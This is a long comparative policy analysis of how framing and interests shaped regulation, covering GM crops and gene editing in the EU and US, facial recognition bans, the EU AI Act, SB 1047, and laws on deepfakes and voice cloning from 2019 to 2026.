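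Farm interests are a more material explanation. Seifert explains that American farmers sold to the world market and needed to keep cutting their costs, while Europe already produced more food than it could use and paid to support small farms. Europe had little to gain from higher yields, and keeping out American crops protected its farmers. Skogstad cites research that found opposition was strongest where organic farmers had joined with environmental and consumer groups. Yet Europe kept importing soya for animal feed, because it needed soya and did not grow it. Economic need seems to have shaped that policy, although feed was also the one use of GM soya that shoppers never saw on a label.

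Farm interests help to explain why European governments lost little by halting GM crop approvals and why the halt lasted, but they don't explain why it began when it did. Europe had surpluses and small farms long before 1996, and the Commission was still approving GM crops in 1997.

Labelling resolved the impasse. Skogstad, who interviewed people involved in the negotiations, reports that the industry had learned it could not dismiss consumers' worries, while groups such as Greenpeace had concluded that an outright ban was unsustainable and that labels might achieve much the same thing. Laws adopted in 2003 required companies to label GM food and trace it from farm to shop. Retailers did not want to stock labelled products, so these hardly ever appeared in European supermarkets, and the disclosure rule worked almost like a ban there.

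Campaigners for labels had a harder time in the United States. Vermont's labelling law took effect in July 2016, and within two weeks Congress had passed a federal law to replace it, skipping the committee stage. Ely and colleagues interpret the speed as an attempt by commercial interests to prevent a national debate. The federal law defines "bioengineered" food partly by the process used to make it, so it brought process into American law. But one branch of the USDA runs the labelling scheme and another assesses the crops, and a label has no effect on approval.

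### Physical risk and the other objections

Some Europeans objected to GM crops because they disliked patents on seeds or the power of American companies, and others because they wanted to protect small farms or thought the crops unnecessary. Yet official disputes were nearly always about danger to health or the environment. Seifert attributes this to the law, which recognised only physical risk as a legitimate reason to restrict the technology.

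He gives several examples of broader tests that failed. In the early 1990s the European Parliament wanted to add a "fourth hurdle", an assessment of social effects, to the usual checks on quality, safety and efficacy, but the Commission refused. Germans discussed a test of "social compatibility" but never put it into their biotechnology law. Austria's law did mention it, but Austrian officials cited possible risks to health and the environment when they banned GM maize. Norway was the exception, with a 1990s law that made approval depend on social usefulness, sustainability and ethics.

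The German sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele, whom Seifert discusses, defended the narrow test on principle. He argued that a legislature should not decide whether a new product is needed, because companies have a basic right to innovate and nobody can predict most social effects or judge them objectively. Opponents of GM crops had a practical reason to accept the test, since a court or ministry could act on a claim about allergies or harm to butterflies. The press also preferred such claims.

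World Trade Organization (WTO) rules narrowed the argument further by requiring governments to base food safety measures on a scientific assessment of risk. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European halt at the WTO in 2003. The EU replied that the science was still uncertain and that it needed time. In 2006 the WTO panel ruled against the EU. According to Skogstad, the panel reasoned that limited evidence could justify a temporary precaution but not a long suspension, and that national bans were unjustified where the EU's own scientists had completed an assessment. The United States had challenged only the delay and the bans, so the EU kept its approval system and its labels.

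The other objections persisted. In 2015 a new EU directive let national governments ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, provided that those reasons did not contradict the European risk assessment. Seventeen countries and four regions used this opt-out that year. The directive did not let them stop imports, which would have restarted the trade dispute.

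Seifert's point makes it harder to test whether frames cause rules. If the law accepts only one kind of argument, official records will be full of that argument, whatever people care about. A researcher who counted the words in European decisions would conclude that fear for health and the environment had produced the restrictions. But the existing law had partly produced that frame, and the response in 2015 suggests how much was missing from the records.

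### Gene editing

Early genetic modification usually inserted a gene from another species at an unpredictable place in the genome. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, and the finished plant may contain no foreign DNA. Some edited plants are identical to ones that could have arisen by chance or through ordinary breeding. They are a good test of the two original frames because a new process may have made a product that is not new.

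In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the GM directive covered gene-edited organisms. The directive exempts an older technique in which breeders cause random mutations, often with radiation or chemicals, and keep the useful ones. The court limited that exemption to methods with a long safety record. Under this process frame, a plant made by random mutation could be exempt while an identical gene-edited plant was regulated.

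The EU has now partly abandoned this position. It adopted a new regulation on 17 June 2026, which entered into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 covers edited plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding, with limits on the size and number of changes. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, the GM laws no longer apply to it. More heavily altered plants go into category 2 and stay under those laws. National governments may still ban the growing of category 2 plants, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

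The process still matters, even in category 1. Companies must label the seed, though not the food, and organic farmers may not use it. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides cannot enter the category, because such crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying. The regulation states that this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique", but it places no such restriction on herbicide-tolerant plants from conventional breeding.

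Supporters described the change in new terms. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes one who said that Parliament had chosen "innovation, competitiveness, and food security", and the main European farm lobby, Copa-Cogeca, called the decision a landmark. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that large seed companies had wanted product-based rules for years. Opponents complained that shoppers would have no way to avoid the new plants. The frame had changed, but so had the interests, since farm organisations now wanted the technology. The old law also had a practical problem, because laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one. Any of these factors might have been enough to change the law, and the record does not isolate the effect of the frame. In England, where ministers could act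 independently of the EU, a 2023 law had already created a lighter system for similar plants.

American law has meanwhile returned to its older rules, at least for now. The USDA's 1987 rules were never purely about the product, because they depended largely on whether a developer had used a plant pest, such as a virus, to make the plant. An edited plant with no pest DNA could escape them, and by 2016 officials had let an edited maize and a mushroom that resists browning go without review. In 2020 the department introduced a new rule based on a plant's properties instead, and exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced. A federal court struck down the rule in December 2024. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the court found that the department had acted arbitrarily by adopting those exemptions and by leaving out its power over noxious weeds. The decision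 brought the old rules back into force, eighteen months before the EU adopted a similar exemption.

The setback came from administrative law, and officials have not changed their view of the technology. In May 2026 USDA stated in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct risks in engineered plants, and asked whether it should keep treating them separately. In June it sent the White House an interim rule that would exempt plants the EPA already regulates, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026).

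The original division between the US and Europe has hardly changed for a crop like Bt-11. On 9 November 2026 the USDA announced a petition from the seed company Pioneer for a new maize that kills caterpillars (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). Officials provisionally found that it posed no greater risk to other plants than the unmodified variety. In Europe the same maize would need full authorisation as a GM organism, because it contains DNA from species that maize cannot cross with. Even without that DNA, the maize would not qualify for category 1 under Europe's new regulation, because it produces an insecticide.

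## AI rules, 2019–2024: risky uses first, then large models

In 2019, American cities began to ban a single use of AI, police facial recognition. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI by what people use it for, whereas the European directive of 1990 had regulated genetic modification itself, whatever the product. People who worried about AI in those years mostly talked about biased decisions and surveillance, and rules on particular uses addressed both. Rules on large models came later, and preventing catastrophe was one of several reasons their supporters gave.

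### Police facial recognition

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The supervisors voted 8 to 1 for the ordinance, according to KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). The ordinance made it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). Companies and residents could still use it and share their footage with the police.

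Campaigners complained that facial recognition misidentified people of colour and would let the police track everybody. The best-known evidence of bias, described in Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), is a finding by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers that systems trained on white male faces were notably bad at identifying black women. But San Francisco's review started because of an error by a different technology, a licence-plate reader. It mistook Denise Green's car for a stolen one, and six officers forced her out of the car and onto her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle the resulting lawsuits (Los Angeles Times, *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools*, 2019). The supervisors seem to have treated the incident as a warning about surveillance tools in general, so how they understood the problem affected what they banned.

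About two dozen state and local governments restricted facial recognition between 2019 and 2021, and the Black Lives Matter protests gave the campaign for these laws momentum. Most of the laws did not apply to companies, partly because a city council can most easily regulate its own departments. But in 2020 Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

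Some governments soon retreated from bans. Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021, but in July 2022 it replaced the ban with a standard that let police use systems scoring at least 98 per cent accuracy in a federal test, with minimal variation across demographic groups. The standard suited the complaint about bias, which a better product can resolve. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared it to fighting police brutality by checking that the gun isn't racist. An accuracy test does not prevent tracking, but the new law separately barred real-time surveillance. It also barred police from using a face match as probable cause in a warrant application.

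The accuracy standard fits the bias frame well, but crime and lobbying also pushed Virginia and other places towards looser rules. *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, notes that the process Virginia used to pass its ban limited developers' input, and that company lobbyists came prepared the next year. In New Orleans, reported homicides had risen by 67 per cent over two years. Metz's *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* reports that the city banned police use in 2020 but in July 2022 let officers ask a superior for permission to use the technology in violent crime investigations. A California ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

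A coalition seeking a ban on face recognition in New York still lists Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis as models on its website. But police do not always follow such laws. New Orleans prohibits using face recognition as a surveillance tool, yet its police secretly received live alerts for two years from a private camera network run by a former officer. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the practice, cites emails showing that officers were still sending the network photos of suspects in November 2025, months after the police said they had paused the arrangement.

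### The AI Act's original design

The Commission's 2021 proposal applied similar concerns to the whole economy. It prohibited a few uses, such as social scoring by governments and systems that manipulate people against their will, and it restricted live biometric identification by police. Uses such as marking exams, assessing evidence in criminal cases and checking travel documents at borders counted as high-risk. Companies could sell such systems if the systems met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The proposal placed almost no new duties on most other AI, such as spam filters and video games, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

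In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), the Commission cited a request from EU leaders to deal with the opacity, complexity, bias and unpredictability of some AI systems so that they respected fundamental rights. The list of high-risk uses follows those concerns closely, so the bias frame helps to explain which uses the Commission chose. The law's legal basis helps to explain why the Commission regulated uses and products at all. It wanted to stop member states from writing conflicting laws, and it relied mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the single market. A law of that kind naturally applies to things people sell or use, and this one left research alone.

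The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### ChatGPT and the two open letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The same model could write a school essay, a phishing email or a legal brief, so it fitted none of the Commission's categories.

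The chatbot also brought an older worry about advanced AI to a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. Its signatories included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, but no major laboratory paused.

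In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the scientists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Unlike the first letter, the statement proposed no remedy. This probably made it easier for companies to sign, and it left governments free to choose almost any instrument.

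### How models entered the AI Act

European officials began discussing general-purpose AI well before either letter. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how the Future of Life Institute (Uuk's employer) and others warned in August 2021 that the draft did not address models with many uses. That November, Slovenia raised the idea of treating such models separately while it chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. Governments discussed a French text on the subject in May 2022, as Agence Europe reported. On 6 December 2022, the Council agreed a position that included duties for general-purpose systems. ChatGPT had appeared six days earlier, too late to have shaped that position.

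In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed much more specific rules than the Council had for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products. Developers would have to identify and reduce risks, test and document their models, and register them in an EU database. Parliament did not classify the models as high-risk by default, so the Act's heaviest obligations would not apply to them automatically (Sidley, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, 2023).

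The reasons members of Parliament gave for regulating models had little to do with extinction. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of them, described a "value chain" approach, in which developers would test a model early for faults such as language bias so that they could deal with problems whatever product it ended up in. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) links this approach to Parliament's wider effort to focus the Act more on fundamental rights. The concern about bias that had produced rules on uses in 2021 could therefore also support rules on models.

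Under the 2021 design of the EU's AI Act, a smaller company that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would have had to show that the tool met the Act's requirements, though it might know very little about the model. According to the text on the European Commission's website, legislators explained in Recital 101, part of the Act's introductory reasoning, that such companies need a good understanding of the models they use, so developers must give them documentation.

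Parliament's text also introduced copyright duties. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes a requirement to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material used for training. The final Act widened this to a summary of all training content and added a duty to have a copyright policy. It exempts developers of most free and open-source models from the documentation duties but not from these two, which suggests that copyright protection had strong support of its own.

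Fear of catastrophe did influence the Act. In April 2023 a group of members of Parliament, including the two who led its work on the Act, responded to the pause letter. They called some of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and promised rules designed for foundation models. The final Act has a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk". The recital explaining the term mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, alongside discrimination and disinformation.

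However, the negotiating record is a poor guide to motives. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, argued in Brussels that it would be unfair to leave the burden to application developers. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* cited a business group representing 45,000 enterprises. People most concerned about catastrophe had good reason to use an argument that small firms would support.

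The opposition was mainly economic. France, Germany and Italy pressed for voluntary codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models, and France and Germany then had promising AI companies. Parliament's approach largely prevailed in December 2023, according to Agence Europe. This sequence suggests that some rules on models were likely even without the extinction frame, which probably had more influence on the stricter tier than on whether models were regulated at all.

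### What the thresholds triggered

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave in tests, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties do not stop anyone from training a larger model, and developers do not need a licence to release one. The Act does not cover a model used only for research before it goes on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. On the grid of point and force, the Act is therefore closer to a standard at release than to a limit on development.

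These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, demand changes or order a model off the market. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. More than twenty companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary code that explains how to meet the duties. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

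On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold was ten times higher than the one in the EU AI Act and triggered fewer obligations. Companies only had to report their training activity, how they protected the model, and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Apart from export controls on chips, these reporting requirements were the federal government's first substantial rule on training large models.

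By July 2024, one company had officially reported a model above the EU's computation threshold, and researchers estimated that several others had crossed it, while the general American threshold was not yet immediately relevant, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) observes. EU legislators also made clear that computation used to refine a model after its initial training counts towards the total. The American order did not specify whether it does, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

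Biden's advisers had taken catastrophic risks seriously, and his 2023 executive order on AI defined the models it covered partly by whether they could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could escape human control. But a president cannot create a licensing system alone. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. His limited legal authority explains the choice of disclosure better than the framing of AI harms does. Relying on presidential power also made the disclosure requirement easy to remove. The Commerce Department proposed regular quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

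### California's SB 1047

Congress had passed no comparable law, so the main American attempt was a California bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

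The bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely before training such a model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not have released it if that risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required annual independent audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and protection for employees who raised concerns. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were. The state attorney general could have sued for violations, with penalties tied to the cost of training.

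SB 1047 thus combined standards during development with a conditional ban on release. It was much more demanding than Biden's order, although developers would not have needed state approval. Legislators weakened it in August 2024 by replacing a proposed new agency with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm happened.

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill. Musk did too, and Anthropic said after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and prominent venture capital firms opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that national security risks were a federal matter. Developers of open models feared being held liable for what strangers did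 with their models. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the global centre of AI.

Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by cost and computation instead of "the system's actual risks". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

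Newsom was right that training computation is an imperfect measure of danger, but his argument for regulating AI by its context of use is weaker. A general-purpose model has no single context when it is released, which is why the EU had moved beyond this approach the year before. Regulating by context also does little to prevent someone from stealing a dangerous model, or from using one in defiance of the rules.

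Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence and "demonstrable risks". He contrasted the bill with others he had signed on "specific, known risks". A rule on training looks premature under that burden of proof. Senator Wiener's office replied that voluntary commitments were not enforceable, and that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

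### The bills Newsom signed

Newsom signed over a dozen AI bills in the 30 days before the veto. The main ones dealt with harms that people could already observe.

| Bill | Harm | Rule | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2839 | Election deepfakes | Bans knowingly spreading deceptive ones near an election | A federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 |
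| AB 2655 | Election deepfakes | Large platforms must remove or label them | The same judge struck it down in August 2025 |
| AB 2355 | Misleading political advertisements | Campaign groups must disclose their use of AI | Took effect in January 2025 |
| SB 926 and SB 981 | Sexual deepfakes | Criminalises making and sharing them; platforms must act on reports | Took effect in January 2025 |
| AB 1831 and SB 1381 | AI-made images of child sexual abuse | Extends existing crimes to cover them | Took effect in January 2025 |
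| AB 2602 and AB 1836 | Digital copies of performers | Limits vague contracts and protects dead performers | Took effect in January 2025 |
| SB 1120 | Automated refusals of health care | A qualified professional must make the decision | Took effect in January 2025 |
| SB 942 | Content that people mistake for real | Large developers must mark AI-made content | Legislators delayed its start from January to August 2026 |
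| AB 2013 | Secrecy about training data | Developers must publish a summary | Took effect in January 2026 |

This is the period's closest case to a direct comparison, because the same governor considered bills from the same legislature within a few weeks. He signed rules on deepfakes and other familiar harms, most of which covered products and uses, and rejected the one major bill about catastrophe and AI development. This result is consistent with the claim about framing.

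But besides being framed differently, SB 1047 would have cost the largest AI companies far more than a ban on fake nudes, and they lobbied against it. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He signed two other bills that placed duties on developers, SB 942 and AB 2013, but these required only labels and a published summary and gave the state no power to hold back a model. A wish to protect the industry would therefore explain his choices about as well as a preference for regulating concrete harms.

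The legislature's votes also count against a strong version of the claim. Lawmakers' attention to everyday harms such as deepfakes did not stop them from passing a demanding bill on catastrophic risk. Laws aimed at familiar harms were not guaranteed to last, either. The judge found that AB 2839 violated free speech and that AB 2655 conflicted with a federal law protecting platforms.

Demand for rules on large models continued despite the narrower laws. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that outside experts would help the state design safeguards, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Three groups that had backed it, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation. The next year, Newsom signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, which also focused on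 the largest developers but relied mainly on disclosure.

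## Deepfakes, fraud and chatbots, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, legislators wrote many rules on fake nudes, cloned voices and chatbots that talk to teenagers about suicide. As expected from the claim about framing, most of these rules bind the person who misuses a tool, the website that hosts the result or the company that sells the finished product. A few apply earlier, to the tests a company runs before release or to events inside its laboratory.

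| Harm | Rule | Whom it binds | Point of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | US Take It Down Act, criminal part | People who publish the images | Use | Ban |
| Sexual deepfakes | US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Online platforms | After publication | Standard (removal within 48 hours) |
| Sexual deepfakes | EU nudification ban | Companies that offer AI systems, and users | Product and use | Ban, but general tools with adequate safeguards stay legal |
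| Election deepfakes | California's AB 2839 and Hawaii's 2024 law | People who spread them | Use | Ban, until courts struck both down |
| Cloned voices in automated calls | US telecoms ruling of 2024 | Callers | Use | Ban without the recipient's consent |
| Payment fraud | UK reimbursement rules | Banks and payment firms | Compensation | Repayment of up to £85,000 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | California's SB 243 | Chatbot operators | Product and compensation | Disclosure and standards |
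| AI safety incidents | US Federal Trade Commission demands | Anthropic and OpenAI | Development and product | Disclosure to the agency |

### Sexual deepfakes in American and European law

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone, whether real or fake, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025), the criminal part seems to target users who post the images, not the platforms. Platforms must separately give victims a way to report images and remove reported images within 48 hours. This duty took effect a year after the signing (National Law Review, 2026). By the next day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces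 it, had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported.

The Act closely follows the story of its best-known campaigner. In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, made fake nudes of her and other girls and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent months asking the company to take them down, and it acted only after Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in. Cruz later co-wrote the bill. The Act has rules for the two culprits in the story, the boy and the platform, but none for the app that made the pictures or the model the app ran on. Framing seems to explain that omission, but industry interests may explain it too, since Meta, Google, X and other large technology companies had endorsed the bill and would have had good reason to fight one that regulated image models.

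European legislators targeted the product. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, contained no ban on nudification apps. A week later, the European Parliament called for urgent action on such apps in a resolution about children online. In late December, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

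Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million that Grok produced in the period, so the figure for children rests on roughly 100 pictures. The Center also counted people in swimwear as sexualised, so its total includes more than fake nudes. X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images.

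Members of the European Parliament from the centre-right to the left called for a ban that same week. Sumsub (2026) quotes one of them, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, as arguing that investigating perpetrators "after the damage is done is not enough" and that the apps had to leave the European market. In Stone's terms, she had moved the blame from the person who makes a picture to the product that makes it easy, and the remedy from investigating perpetrators to banning the apps. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) reported on 22 January that the Commission said it was looking into the matter. On 26 March the European Parliament backed a position that included the ban by 569 votes to 45. Negotiators for Parliament and the national governments agreed on the ban in May, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider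 AI Act rules* (2026) calls global outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

Grok was the likely trigger, since a draft with no ban in November had one by March. These dates are weaker evidence of why the ban took the form it did. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law and that the Omnibus was an opportunity to fill it. The AI Act governs what companies may put on the European market, so a ban added to it was almost bound to be a product rule. Other EU laws already covered other points, which left the product itself to regulate. A 2024 directive told member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, let the Commission open an investigation of X in January, but it does not cover stand-alone apps, as Tech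 Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans companies from offering AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also bans a company from offering a general system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Users may not use any AI system for these purposes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). In the summer, a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that it was still unclear how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would share enforcement (*EU lawmakers move to ban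 AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

The legislators wrote that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. A company may train a model that could undress anyone, so long as it does not put a version without safeguards on the market. The rule on general systems still affects development, because the measures the legislators suggest include cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse. In practice, the rule works as a safety standard that companies apply to themselves at release, and no official checks the system before sale.

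The ban also applies only to realistic depictions of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, which leaves out partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January would probably still be legal.

A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Few developers of general image models would meet that test, since their models also have legitimate uses. The law shows that framing AI harms as sexual abuse can lead legislators to regulate development, though so far only for tools that have no other purpose.

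### The other half of the Digital Omnibus

The amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, such as those that mark exams, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028. Someone who saw only the final law might suspect a trade, in which a popular ban gave political cover for the delays.

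The sequence does not support that reading. The postponement was the reason for the Omnibus, and the Commission had proposed it more than a month before the Grok episode. The stated reasons were that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, many governments had not set up supervisory authorities, and keeping the old date would have raised costs without good cause. Legislators justified the ban on unrelated grounds, saying that non-consensual images are a form of sexual violence and that the spread of the apps had created an urgent need for an explicit prohibition.

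The stated reason for the delay was true but probably incomplete. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission was under pressure to make Europe more competitive. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which will apply whether or not the standards are ready, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

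The delay also did not affect the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, which the Commission could begin to enforce in August 2026 as planned. It postponed rules on bias and error in everyday decisions, which are familiar harms too. The Omnibus is therefore poor evidence that attention to fake nudes drew governments away from regulating frontier models.

Bundling the delay with the ban let politicians describe a single vote in different ways. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Arba Kokalari told entrepreneurs in the June debate that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara said he was proud of the ban. Bundling may also have made the delay easier for some members to accept. But the final vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, weaker support than in March, when the package also contained both measures.

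### Election deepfakes and free speech

American states that banned deceptive election videos faced First Amendment challenges. The main example is California's AB 2839, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024. That July, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, had published a fake advertisement that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris appear to call herself unqualified. Elon Musk shared it, and Newsom said such videos should be illegal. Kohls sued as soon as the bill became law.

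Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks. Because the law singled out speech by its content, the state had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to protect elections. Mendez found that it had not, since people could answer a false video with more speech and candidates could already sue for defamation. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". It allowed labelled parody, but the required label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. In August 2025 Mendez struck the law down permanently. The companion law on platforms, AB 2655, was struck down the same month because it conflicted with Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

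A federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's ban in January 2026, also on free-speech grounds, after a challenge by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. An appeals court refused in 2025 to block Minnesota's 2023 law, but did not decide whether it was constitutional. The court ruled that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that a second plaintiff had waited too long to sue.

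These rulings matter for the argument about framing because legislators had chosen the instrument that the frame suggests. They saw the harm as a voter deceived by a fake video, so they banned spreading fake videos near an election. This led them to restrict speech where American law protects it most strongly, and the courts struck down the bans. A count of enacted statutes would still include a use ban in each state.

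Laws against sexual deepfakes have been less vulnerable to such challenges, because the images injure an identifiable person and add little to public debate. Some of these laws may still be struck down. In July 2026 xAI sued to stop Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the apps but considers the statute far too broad and plainly unconstitutional. EU legislators faced a weaker version of the same objection. They acknowledged in the Omnibus that their ban interferes with freedom of expression, but justified the interference by the ban's narrow scope. American and European responses to fake nudes therefore differ partly because of different constitutional limits.

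### Voice cloning and fraud

Early in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which every colleague on the screen was a deepfake. Fraud was already a crime everywhere, so governments didn't need new laws to prohibit it. They mostly raised penalties or placed legal duties on telecom and payment firms.

The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, issued the first American rule on cloned voices. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The next month the regulator ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's consent. The ruling did not apply to the firm whose software cloned the voice. The regulator fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million,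 and the company that transmitted them paid $1 million.

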